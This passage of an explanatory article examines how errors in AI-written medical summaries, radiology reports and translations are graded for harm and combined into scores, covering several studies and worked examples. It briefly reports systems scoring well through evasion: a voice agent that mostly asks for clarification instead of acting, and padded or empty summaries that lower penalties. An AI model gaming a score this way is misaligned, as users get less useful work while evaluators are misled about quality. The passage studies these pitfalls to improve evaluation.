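All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product, and two of them graded the harm. The consequence test is still a good one because it takes one sentence to explain and makes clear that the grade assumes nobody catches the error.

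### Harm scales from incident reports

Some researchers grade errors in medical text with scales adapted from those hospitals use to grade injuries after something has gone wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), rewording its levels to describe potential harm. The adapted scale runs from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (death), with 3 for temporary harm and 4 for permanent harm.

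GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits from the doctors' notes. Of the summaries, 47% omitted relevant information and 42% contained a hallucination, but the mean harm score across all errors was only 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or higher. One summary left out that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out the pressure inside the patient's eye. The third error, which scored 6, was a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

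That last error arose because the researchers had used software to remove details that might identify patients from the notes, and GPT-4 filled one of the gaps with an invented diagnosis. A hospital that used its own complete notes would not have had the gap. Filled gaps were the most common kind of hallucination, and follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged were the second most common. This probably helps explain why hallucinations had the lowest mean score, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for details that contradicted the notes. Asgari and colleagues found the opposite order for hallucinations and omissions, so it isn't safe to assume that either order holds for other kinds of text.

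Two reviewers had checked each summary for errors, but a single emergency physician assigned all the harm scores. Nobody knows whether a second physician would have agreed. Some levels are also hard to tell apart, since the definitions of 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury.

Someone who grades potential harm has to imagine both the patient and the injury, whereas an incident report describes a known patient and an injury that has already happened. The scale does not specify whether to grade the worst outcome or the most likely one, so two physicians can use it correctly and still give different scores. If a summary gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, one physician might picture the patient dying and choose 7, while another might picture a pharmacist querying the prescription and choose 1.

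Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) gave a similar warning in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, which tested Med-PaLM, an early medical model from Google. They noted that physicians often disagree about severity even after real incidents, when far more is known about the circumstances. The answers they tested also had no specific intended use or setting. They therefore treated their harm ratings as subjective estimates and did not assume that the AHRQ scale was valid for this purpose.

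In the Med-PaLM evaluation, clinicians rated separately how severe the harm could be if someone acted on an answer and how likely that harm was, whereas the adapted scale combines the two. They judged 29.7% of the answers from the model's predecessor potentially harmful, compared with 5.9% of Med-PaLM's and 5.7% of those written by clinicians. Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate content slightly more often than its predecessor's (18.7% compared with 16.1%), but they omitted important information much less often (15.3% compared with 47.6%). The clinicians' judgments of harm seem to have depended more on omissions than on wrong content, although only one clinician rated each answer.

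Using several raters helps little if averaging hides their disagreements. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial products that write consultation notes. Four doctors graded every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged the four grades. If one doctor graded an error 5 and the other three graded it 1, the average would be 2, which the scale defines as negligible. Keeping the highest grade alongside the average would preserve the one doctor's warning.

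### Grading actions instead of sentences

A clinician can avoid some of this guesswork by grading what the text recommends doing for a particular patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this principle, built from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The test has 100 cases, each with ten variants that change details without changing the right advice.

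For every case, the researchers collected possible actions from eight language models, both sensible and harmful ones, and merged the duplicates. This left 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated each option independently, which produced 12,747 ratings on a nine-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Error and severity |
|---|---|---|
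| 9, 8 or 7 | the answer should recommend this | leaving it out is a severe, moderate or mild omission |
| 6, 5 or 4 | uncertain | none |
| 3, 2 or 1 | the answer should not recommend this | including it is a mild, moderate or severe error |

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. The stronger of two sample answers was to cancel the next dose and refer her to an allergy specialist. The weaker was to give the infusion more slowly, with extra drugs to prevent a reaction. A physician who knows the case can grade these actions without guessing how a reader would interpret a sentence. The physicians also rated the list of actions once for all the systems, so no answer's style could influence the grades, and each omission had a severity grade before anyone checked the answers for omissions.

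An option counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise its severity drops by one level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tests whether models repeat a doctor's harmful suggestions, instead keeps the more severe label when two clinicians disagree. If each physician independently had an even chance of calling a borderline action severe, all three would do so 12.5% of the time, while at least one of two would do so 75% of the time. Rates of "severe harm" from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

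The physicians' ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. This is good agreement on whether to take an action, but weaker evidence of agreement on severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering. Depending on the system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for recommending nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

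Some of those omissions may reflect strict grading. A language model compared each answer with the list, and it often recorded an omission when the answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The grading was probably not careless, since the model's grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades matched each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results best describe the harm that could follow if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan.

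Even so, omissions also made up most of the serious errors in the other two studies. In the study of note-writing products, the doctors gave an average grade of 4 or more to only 5.3% of omissions, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the errors with those grades. In Asgari and colleagues' data, they made up 77% of the major errors. A scheme that covers only false statements would miss most of the serious errors in all three studies.

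### Scoring an X-ray report by its findings

Radiology reports are easier to break into parts than consultation notes because they are mostly a series of findings. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to compare a generated chest X-ray report with a radiologist's reference report and calculate a score from graded errors. GPT-5.2 makes the judgments, following guidelines that the researchers wrote with radiologists.

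The model first lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each a weight:

| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| urgent | 1 | a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest |
| actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | a nodule in the lung |
| not actionable | 0.25 | an extra rib |
| expected or harmless | 0 | wear in an older patient's spine |

The weight of an error can depend on the patient. An error about calcium in the wall of the aorta gets no weight if the patient is 75, because calcium is expected at that age, but in a 25-year-old the calcium may need investigation.

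Next, the model matches the findings. A finding that appears only in the reference counts as missing, and one that appears only in the generated report counts as false. If a finding appears in both, the model checks eight attributes, including its location, size and severity. An attribute error adds 0.5 if it could change the patient's treatment and nothing otherwise. For example, putting a nodule in the wrong lung adds 0.5, as does mismeasuring a nodule smaller than 6 mm by more than 2 mm.

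A matched finding $i$ with weight $w_i$ and attribute errors that total $E_i$ earns partial credit. The total credit is

$$C = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}$$

The raw score subtracts the total weight of the false findings, $F$, and divides by the total weight of the findings in the reference, $W$:

$$S = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

If $S$ is zero or more, it is the final score. If it is negative, the final score is

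$$-\frac{A}{1 + A}, \quad \text{where } A = F - C$$

so that it can approach −1 but never reach it. When the reference contains nothing of weight, a report without weighted false findings scores 1.

Suppose the reference describes a collapsed lung that needs urgent treatment (weight 1) and a nodule in the left lung (0.5). The generated report misses the collapsed lung, puts the nodule in the right lung and adds a moderate collection of fluid that isn't there (0.5). Only the nodule earns credit:

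$$C = 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.25$$

The reference weight is 1.5, so the raw score is

$$S = \frac{0.25 - 0.5}{1.5} \approx -0.17$$

Since this is negative, the final score uses $A = 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$:

$$-\frac{0.25}{1.25} = -0.2$$

If the report had also found the collapsed lung, its credit would be 1.25 and its score 0.5.

A report that calls everything normal when it isn't scores zero. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because radiologists often start from a normal template and add the abnormal findings. A negative score suggests that correcting the draft would take longer than starting from the template. This is a sensible measure of editing work, but not of harm to the patient. In the example, a report that missed both findings and invented nothing would score 0, which is better than −0.2, although the collapsed lung would go untreated with either report.

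Negative scores also don't change when a report misses more findings, because the final formula leaves out $W$. If the reference contained a second urgent finding and the report missed that too, the score would still be −0.2.

Baharoon and colleagues tested the method on ReXVal, a dataset of 50 reference reports and four sets of generated ones. Six radiologists had counted the errors in the generated reports and labeled them significant or insignificant. For the four sets, the table gives the range of Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the reports identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

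| Measure from CRIMSON | τ with the radiologists' counts of significant errors |
|---|---|
| final score | 0.61–0.71 |
| number of errors, unweighted | 0.72–0.74 |
| errors weighted by severity | 0.77–0.80 |

Weighting by severity improved the match by 0.04 to 0.08 in every set. The gain is small for 50 reports per set, and the confidence intervals overlap. The final score did worse than a plain count, partly because it also gives credit for correct findings, which the radiologists did not count.

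The radiologists' labels also limit the comparison because their totals count every significant error once, whether it is a missed nodule or a missed collapsed lung. A severity weight can help here by giving trivial errors little or no influence, but the comparison can't show whether an urgent finding should count twice as much as an actionable one.

### Disagreement about which errors matter

The radiologists in ReXVal did not agree closely with one another. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the radiologists' error counts in six categories and found that the average correlation between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. They conclude that a high correlation with these counts is not enough to show that a scoring method is reliable. Their figures probably overstate the disagreement, because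 many reports would have had no errors in a given category, and a single differing mark then has a large effect. The radiologists agree much better when researchers pool all the errors in a report.

*RadMatch*, from September 2026, tests the same question more directly on CT scans. A language model rewrote 100 reports by radiologists in three versions each, with up to seven planned errors per version. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original without knowing what the model had changed. Their counts of all errors agreed at 0.69 on Kendall's τ, but their counts of significant errors agreed at only 0.40. Every planned error was meant to be significant, but the radiologists labeled only 29% of the errors they recorded as significant. The recorded errors also included unplanned ones.

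The researchers conclude that radiologists disagree more about which errors matter than about which exist. Low error counts may explain some of the drop. The radiologists recorded an average of 2.6 errors per reading, fewer than one of them significant, so disagreement about one error can change the order of two reports. But radiologists also disagreed more about significance than existence when they reviewed the program's own decisions on 60 other studies. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed that only 75 of the 100 errors it had called significant were significant. Similarly, most of the omissions that Lin and colleagues' reviewers rejected in hospital summaries were real but seemed unimportant.

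Li and colleagues also worked with clinicians to collect changes of the same kind that do and don't matter:

| Kind of change | Significant | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| size or distance | a 3 cm mass becomes 8 cm | a breathing tube 1 cm from the fork of the windpipe becomes 0.9 cm |
| severity | a mildly enlarged heart becomes severely enlarged | "severe" becomes "moderate-to-severe" |
| location | rib fractures move from left to right | "left retrocardiac" becomes "behind the heart on the left side" |

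*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 400 such pairs of reports, half of which differed in a way that mattered.

| Evaluator | Significant differences recognised | Harmless differences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |

Most of the models treated too many harmless changes as significant. A model that called every difference significant would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so a high detection rate alone is little evidence that a model can tell significant changes from harmless ones. The CRIMSON figures are somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues chose its cutoff between significant and harmless on the same 400 pairs.

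They also tried splitting the task in two, so that the model first listed the differences and then graded them one at a time. GPT-5.1 improved from 42.5% to 69.5% on harmless differences and lost little on significant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84.0% to 51.0% on harmless differences. Listing something as a discrepancy may make a model more likely to call it serious, but that would not explain why GPT-5.1 improved.

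These models are about a year old, but the difficulty remains with newer ones. *RadMatch* ran with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All but one very small model agreed with the radiologists about significant CT errors at between 0.40 and 0.48, about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. A better model is unlikely to score much higher on this test while the human labels differ so much.

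### Whether text alone is enough

Some of the disagreement comes from missing facts about the patient. CRIMSON needs the patient's age to grade calcium in the aorta, and *RadMatch* also uses the reason for the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" (no blood clot in the lungs) is a routine remark in many reports, but leaving it out is a critical error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for a clot. CRIMSON would miss this omission because it ignores normal findings. The report alone is not enough to grade an error's possible harm, but adding a short description of the patient and the clinical question may be.

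Predicting actual harm requires more than that. In simplified form,

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{nobody notices}) \times P(\text{someone acts on it}) \times \text{average harm if they do}$$

where the second probability applies to errors that nobody has noticed. The text and the patient's record give evidence mainly about the last term. For illustration, suppose that a tenfold overdose would do 100 units of harm but a pharmacist catches 99 out of 100, while a missing allergy would do 20 units and goes unnoticed a quarter of the time. If clinicians act on every error they miss, the expected harm is 1 unit for the overdose and 5 for the allergy. Any of the harm scales above would probably give the overdose the higher grade.

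Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans, but they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The quality of the text was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the plan. This comparison does not show how often physicians follow harmful advice, and the physicians were writing plans for a study, not treating patients.

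Clinicians can reasonably grade harm from text when they judge how badly the patient could fare if someone relied on the text as written. Asgari and colleagues' test and NOHARM's ratings are both conditional in this way. Such grades are useful for deciding which errors to fix first and for comparing systems that do the same job for the same readers. They don't show how many patients a system would injure. Draper and colleagues say that a full risk assessment would also need the probability of each error, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their scores as rates of real events.

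The grades are also a poor basis for comparing uses. A wrong dose in a draft that a doctor will review is less dangerous than the same dose in a chatbot's reply to a patient, even though both errors could have the same wording and conditional grade. Researchers could measure that difference by planting errors of known severity in draft notes, having clinicians review the notes under normal time pressure, and counting how many errors of each severity remain in the signed notes.

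## Combining errors into one score

An editor can work directly from a list of graded errors, but developers need a single score to rank two systems or train one. Someone therefore has to decide how many repeated sentences are as bad as one wrong date. The scoring formula usually expresses this decision as two or three small numbers, and changing them can change which text scores higher.

### The general formula

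Most formulas in use are versions of the same sum. The penalty for a text with $n$ errors is

$$P = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \, s_i$$

where $t_i$ is the weight of the type of error $i$, $s_i$ is its severity weight, and $L$ is the length of the text, or 1 if the formula ignores length. Some schemes then set a maximum penalty, and some subtract the penalty from 100 to get a deduction score.

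*Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) weights errors by both type and severity. A company that translates drug leaflets could, for example, count terminology errors double. If the evaluators don't grade severity, they multiply the number of errors of each type by that type's weight.

Most researchers give nearly every type a weight of 1 and let severity do the work. The best-known weights come from Freitag and colleagues:

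| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| neutral | 0 |
| minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| any other minor error | 1 |
| major error | 5 |
| segment too garbled to separate its errors | 25 |

The researchers chose a weight of 5 for major errors by experiment. They kept the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 up to the 10 that the MQM standard recommended, and resampled their data to test how stable the ranking of translation systems was at each weight. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. This is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

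A minor punctuation error has a weight of 0.1 because details such as quotation mark style or spacing don't change the meaning, and software can correct them. Freitag and colleagues wanted such errors to count mainly when two systems were otherwise equal. A comma error that changes the meaning of a sentence is major and has the usual weight of 5.

Other researchers soon adopted these weights. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) applied them to errors that a language model found, and *MQM Re-Annotation* still used a severity-weighted sum in 2025. Researchers agree less on how to weight critical errors. The penalty is 10 points in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), 25 in *MQM-APE* (2024) and 100 in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*.

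Some schemes also give major and minor errors much closer weights. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) uses more than 74,000 reviews of translation jobs from the company Translated, where a major error counted only twice as much as a minor one. Kim and colleagues grade errors from 1 to 4 and subtract the sum of the grades, so a segment with errors graded 2, 1 and 3 scores −6, and an error of the worst grade, 4, counts only as much as four errors of grade 1.

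The scales also differ. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) notes that WMT's 2022 data contained two kinds of MQM score. Scores for English-to-German translations ran from −25 to 0, while scores for translations into Russian had a maximum of 100 and no minimum. A score of 0 therefore meant a perfect translation into German but a poor one into Russian.

### What adding assumes

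Adding up weighted errors treats a fixed number of minor errors as equal to one serious error. If a wrong closure date has a weight of 5 and a repeated sentence has a weight of 1, five repeated sentences count as much as one wrong date, although any haulier would consider the wrong date worse.

Adding the weights also assumes that the harm from one error doesn't depend on the others. If a summary wrongly reported that the council had voted to keep the bridge open, a wrong weight limit in the next sentence would do little more harm, because the haulier would be driving to the bridge anyway. Other errors make each other worse. If a summary gives the closure date twice, a careful reader could notice the contradiction when one date is wrong, but not when the same wrong date appears both times.

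Harm may not be proportional to the number of errors either. Few readers would care about one spelling mistake on a page, but twenty might make them distrust correct figures. Any single score needs some rule for combining errors, and adding them up remains an option, but these problems are a reason not to read much into small differences between totals.

### When the order flips

Summary A has two major errors and two minor ones, leaving the missing bus exemption aside for now. Summary B has seven minor errors. The better score depends on the weight of a major error:

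| Minor weight | Major weight | Summary A | Summary B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (a plain count) | 4 | 7 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 7 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 7 | B |

With a minor weight of 1, the order changes at the major weight $w^*$ that makes the two totals equal. If $M$ is the number of major errors in a summary and $m$ the number of minor ones, then

$$w^* = \frac{m_B - m_A}{M_A - M_B} = \frac{7 - 2}{2 - 0} = 2.5$$

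Summary A scores better when the weight is below 2.5, and Summary B scores better when it is above. If one text has more errors of both kinds, $w^*$ is negative, so no positive weight can change the order. Designers can therefore check whether the weights affect a comparison before debating them.

Counting the omission as a third major error lowers the flip point to 5/3 (about 1.7), and counting it as minor lowers it to 2. At Translated's major weight of 2, Summary A would win if nobody counted the omission, tie if it were minor and lose if it were major. Whether a missing fact counts as an error can therefore affect the ranking as much as the choice of weights.

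Kim and colleagues count grades 1 and 2 as minor and grades 3 and 4 as major. Under their rule, the result would depend on each error's exact grade, which the labels "minor" and "major" don't specify. Summary A could lose 8 to 12 points and Summary B 7 to 14.

### Dividing by length

A plain sum of error weights penalises long texts. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a segment with two major errors scores −10. Repeating both the source and its translation would lower the score to −20, although the translation would be no worse. This matters most for paragraphs and whole documents, whose lengths vary widely.

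Dividing by the number of words solves this problem. Per 100 words, Summary A loses 28.6 points (12 points over 42 words) and Summary B loses 8.3 (7 points over 84 words). Summary B now ranks higher even on a plain count, with 8.3 errors per 100 words against 9.5 for Summary A. Dividing by length can therefore change a ranking even when the weights stay the same.

But the division also rewards padding. If Summary A gained 42 words of faultless but useless text, its penalty would fall from 28.6 to 14.3 per 100 words, while a haulier would still arrive at a closed bridge. The padding doesn't even have to be faultless. With $k$ new minor errors in the added words, the penalty per word is lower than before whenever

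$$\frac{12 + k}{84} < \frac{12}{42}$$

which is true for any $k$ below 12. Added text improves the score as long as it has fewer penalty points per word than the text already there, so the worst texts have the most to gain from padding.

Using the length of the source avoids this. Translated's reviewers calculated errors per thousand words of the source document:

$$\text{EPT} = 1000 \times \frac{m + 2M}{w}$$

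where $w$ is the number of words in the source. The newspaper item has 37 words, so Summary A scores 162 and Summary B scores 189, and padding changes neither figure unless it contains errors. All summaries of the same item have the same divisor, which means that the division never changes their order. It only makes results from short and long sources easier to compare.

An open-ended question has no source text to measure, so it is safer to compare answers of similar length or to report the penalty and the length separately. Kocmi and colleagues also found that error counts divided by length matched annotators' overall ratings less closely than plain counts did. Those annotators were rating segments of translations, and people may react differently to texts that vary more in length.

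### Caps

Without a limit, one terrible passage can dominate an average. In a set of 100 segments, a single segment with 200 penalty points raises the average by 2, as much as two minor errors in every segment would. Many formulas therefore have a cap. *MQM-APE* uses

$$\text{score} = \max(-25,\; -25N_{\text{critical}} - 5N_{\text{major}} - N_{\text{minor}})$$

where each $N$ is the number of errors at that severity level. The cap keeps the score from sinking too far when the evaluator, here a language model, reports too many errors. This is useful protection against false alarms.

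Once a score reaches the cap, however, further errors don't change it. Under this formula, a segment with one critical error scores −25 even if it also has ten major errors. Under WMT's 2026 rule, a translation reaches zero after ten major errors, and an eleventh doesn't lower the score. A developer who removes half the errors from a very bad text may therefore see no improvement in its score, and a policy in training may get no extra reward for the same change. CRIMSON's formula for radiology reports has a softer limit, since each further false finding lowers a negative score by less.

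Caps distort scores most when penalties are also divided by text length. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) evaluated translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. Each translation's score was 100 minus its penalty points per 100 words, with a minimum of zero. The error weights were 1, 5 and 25.

A sentence of 25 words or fewer scores zero if it contains a critical error, and a ten-word sentence also scores zero if it contains two major errors. The texts were everyday conversation, in which short sentences are common. One model, Fanar-9B, averaged 6.46 out of 100 for translations from English into Moroccan Arabic, so most of its sentences probably scored at or near zero. The average shows that the translations were bad but gives little information about how bad the worst ones were.

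If a cap is necessary, the designers should report how many texts reach it. If many do, the cap is too low for that material.

### Gates

A gate is a rule that fails a text whatever its total score. The usual gate fails any text with even one critical error, on the grounds that no amount of correct text makes up for it.

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, compared results with and without a gate. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half came from *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory with two published English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two experts marked the errors in every translation and discussed their differences until they agreed. Each error carried a penalty of 1, 5 or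 25 points, and the score was 100 minus the total penalty per 100 words.

A score of 95 or more was a high pass, and a score from 87 up to 95 was a low pass. Zainaldin and colleagues set these marks after looking at how the scores were distributed and how well the translations conveyed Galen's meaning. They then applied the gate:

| Work | Passed on points | Passed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures* | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
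| drug recipes | 19 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

Nine translations had enough points to pass but contained at least one critical error. All nine were low passes.

In a translation of 250 words, one critical error deducts 10 points, so a text with no other errors scores 90 and passes. In any text of more than about 192 words, a single critical error deducts less than 13 points, which isn't enough to fail the text. Even a weight of 100 wouldn't guarantee a failure, because in a document of 2,000 words it would deduct only 5 points.

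The gate also changed the comparison between models. On the drug recipes, seven of Claude's ten translations passed on points alone, compared with five of ChatGPT's. With the gate, each model had four passes. Ten passages are too few to rank the models, but a buyer who saw only the pass rates would have reached a different conclusion under each rule.

The better rule depends on the reader. Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the gate for people who can't check the Greek. An expert who can spot and correct an isolated error may still find the translation useful.

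Gates have two weaknesses. They are stricter on long texts, which have more chances to contain a critical error. If critical errors occurred independently at a rate of one per 1,000 words, about 18% of 200-word texts would fail, but 86% of 2,000-word texts would. Designers can avoid this by applying the gate to sections of similar length. Gates can also fail a text because of a single judgment that an error is critical rather than major, a distinction annotators find hard to draw, so it would be sensible to have a second person confirm any critical error before the text fails.

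### How much the weights matter

Summary A and Summary B swap ranks easily because one has all the major errors and the other has most of the minor ones. Real systems often differ less in their mix of errors. Freitag and colleagues published separate totals for major and minor errors, so their rankings can be roughly recalculated with a major weight of 1 instead of 5. The human translations would still rank first in both language pairs and the same system would still rank last, but several systems in the middle would swap ranks. For Chinese-to-English, a system's rank depended almost entirely on its major errors, because the penalty for minor errors ranged only from 0.74 to 0.82 points per segment, while the penalty for major errors ranged from 2.71 to 5.08.

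Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, tested the weights on translations of 5,538 Chinese social media posts, with errors graded by how badly they distorted the emotion of the original. They repeatedly drew two random samples, ranked the scores in each and measured how similar the rankings were. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave a correlation of 0.27. Raising the critical weight to 15 or 25 gave about 0.05, and so did weights of 1, 3 and 9.

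Qian and colleagues chose 1, 5 and 10 on this basis, but the test is weak. It compared random samples of posts instead of translation systems, and even 0.27 is a low correlation. Weights of 1, 3 and 9 are also so close to 1, 5 and 10 that a real difference in stability is unlikely to be this large.

A recent study of voice agents suggests that it matters more which behavior counts as an error than how heavy the weights are. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 systems on phone calls in which the sound should change what the agent does. In one call, someone asks to schedule a disconnection of their electricity while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The penalty for a wrong action was the product of two weights:

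| What was at stake | Weight | What the agent did | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| life and safety | 10 | carried out an unsafe request | 1 |
| financial loss or fraud | 5 | missed a duty, for example by doing nothing | 0.5 |
| duty to a vulnerable customer | 4 | took protective action without need | 0.2 |
| privacy or compliance | 2 | asked a question or passed the call on | 0.1 |
| poor service | 1 | | |

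Replacing the weights for what was at stake with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 did not change the ranking of the systems, perhaps because every system faced the same calls and no system's mistakes were concentrated in one category. But the middle of the ranking changed when Mangla counted only unsafe actions, or when Mangla raised the penalty for asking a question or passing the call on from 0.1 to 0.5.

When a call required protective action, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni asked for clarification 73% of the time. Because the penalty for asking was low, it was one of the three safest systems by total penalty, although it took exactly the right action on only 9% of the calls. Designers of scores for summaries face a similar choice about whether to penalize omissions, since a summary that says very little can avoid most other errors.

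### Where the points come from

A table of weights doesn't show how much each error type affects the final score, because that also depends on how often annotators mark it. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, give the figures for the English-to-German translations in WMT's 2024 contest. Some of the 23 types were:

| Error type | Marks | Average weight | Penalty points | Share of all points |
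|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 12,749 | 45% |
| unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.81 | 3,620 | 13% |
| grammar | 1,052 | 1.99 | 2,088 | 7% |
| segment too garbled to analyse | 39 | 25.00 | 975 | 3% |
| omission | 187 | 4.10 | 767 | 3% |
| punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 262 | 1% |

The total was about 28,150 points. Nearly half came from mistranslation, so a system that avoided every other type of error could still score badly. The 39 garbled segments added almost four times as many points as the 1,884 punctuation errors. If minor punctuation errors had the usual weight of 1, punctuation would account for about 6.5% of the points.

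An error type with a tiny share can still decide which of two translations ranks higher. DiIanni and Deutsch imagined a perfect detector for each error type, which found every error of that type and nothing else, and compared its scores with the full human scores. The punctuation detector came third of the 23 on a measure based only on whether each pair of translations was correctly ordered or correctly called a tie, but fifteenth on one that also counted the size of the differences. When two translations have the same major and minor errors, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to separate them. Freitag and colleagues intended this, but it means that a close ranking may reflect comma placement.

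### Fitting the weights to human ratings

Another way to choose weights is to ask people for overall ratings and calculate which weights best predict those ratings. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators marked the errors in each translated segment and then rated the whole segment from 0 to 100. The weights that best predicted the ratings were 1 for a minor error and 4.8 for a major one.

This weight is very close to the 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen by a different method, which is some support for it. But the annotators could see their own error marks when they gave their ratings, so the labels "minor" and "major" probably influenced the ratings. They were also judging translations into German for a study, and didn't have to make any decisions based on the text.

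Fitted weights also reproduce any biases in the ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the crowdworkers either missed factual errors or didn't mind them, so weights fitted to their ratings would give factual errors a low weight. Tuning a system to the resulting score would do little to make its dates accurate. One purpose of marking errors separately is to catch what an overall impression misses, and fitting the weights to overall impressions partly defeats that purpose.

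Fitted weights are also unreliable for rare errors. If a dataset contains only three critical errors, their weight will depend mostly on who rated those three texts. The designers would have to set that weight by judgment or use a gate.

For a text with a known purpose, it may be better to ask the intended readers how they would weigh one type of error against another. A haulier, for example, could say how many repeated sentences would be as bad as one wrong closure date. The answers would probably vary a lot, but their range would show which weights are worth testing. If the same system wins at every weight in that range, the exact weight doesn't matter.

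### Reporting the counts beside the score

The simplest protection against badly chosen weights is to publish the error counts. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026) does this in its scorecards for French translations of research abstracts. Each row shows an error type, the number of errors at each severity level and the resulting points. In one abstract, complex noun phrases had one minor error, worth 1 point, and three major errors, worth 5 points each, for a total of 16. Readers who think 5 points is too many for a major error can use the counts to recalculate the score.

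A short version for the two summaries would be:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| words | 42 | 84 |
| critical errors | 0 | 0 |
| major errors | 2 | 0 |
| minor errors | 2 | 7 |
| ungraded | missing bus exemption | none |
| penalty with weights of 5 and 1 | 12 | 7 |
| penalty per 100 words | 28.6 | 8.3 |

A note under the table should give the flip point of 2.5, and 1.7 if the omission is major.

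The report should also describe the annotators, because different people can give the same translations very different totals. Kocmi and colleagues had two groups mark errors in the same German translations by the same method. One group marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other 1.00, for average penalties of 1.1 and 2.2. Yet the group that marked more errors gave slightly higher overall ratings (84.5 against 81.8). WMT's own annotators, using MQM, had marked 3.37 errors per segment in these translations, for a penalty of 7.1. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated the MQM annotation with other professionals, the penalty was only 1.2, but 94.9% of system pairs were in the same order under both sets of MQM scores. One group's totals can therefore be used to rank systems fairly well, but a pass mark based on them may be far too strict or too lenient for another group.

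## Deducting for errors or crediting strengths

Penalty points measure only what is wrong with a text. An empty summary of the bridge story has no wrong dates or repeated sentences, so under WMT's 2026 rule it would score 100 unless someone deducted points for omissions. An evasive summary, such as "The council made a decision about a bridge", would also score 100, compared with 75 for Summary A.

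A credit-based score starts at zero and adds points for what the text does well. For a summary, the simplest version is the share of key facts it conveys.

### Three summaries in three orders

Suppose a cautious model writes Summary C:

> An inspection found cracks in two piers of Mill Lane bridge. Repairs will cost £1.2 million.

This summary is correct but dull, and it never mentions the closure. It conveys two of the six key facts, while Summary A conveys three. A mixed score could add 5 points for each key fact conveyed, subtract 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, and divide the total by the 30 points available. Summary A would earn 15 points and lose 12.

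| | Deduction, ignoring omissions | Credit | Credit minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty summary | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Summary A | 75 | 50% | 10% |
| Summary C | 100 | 33% | 33% |
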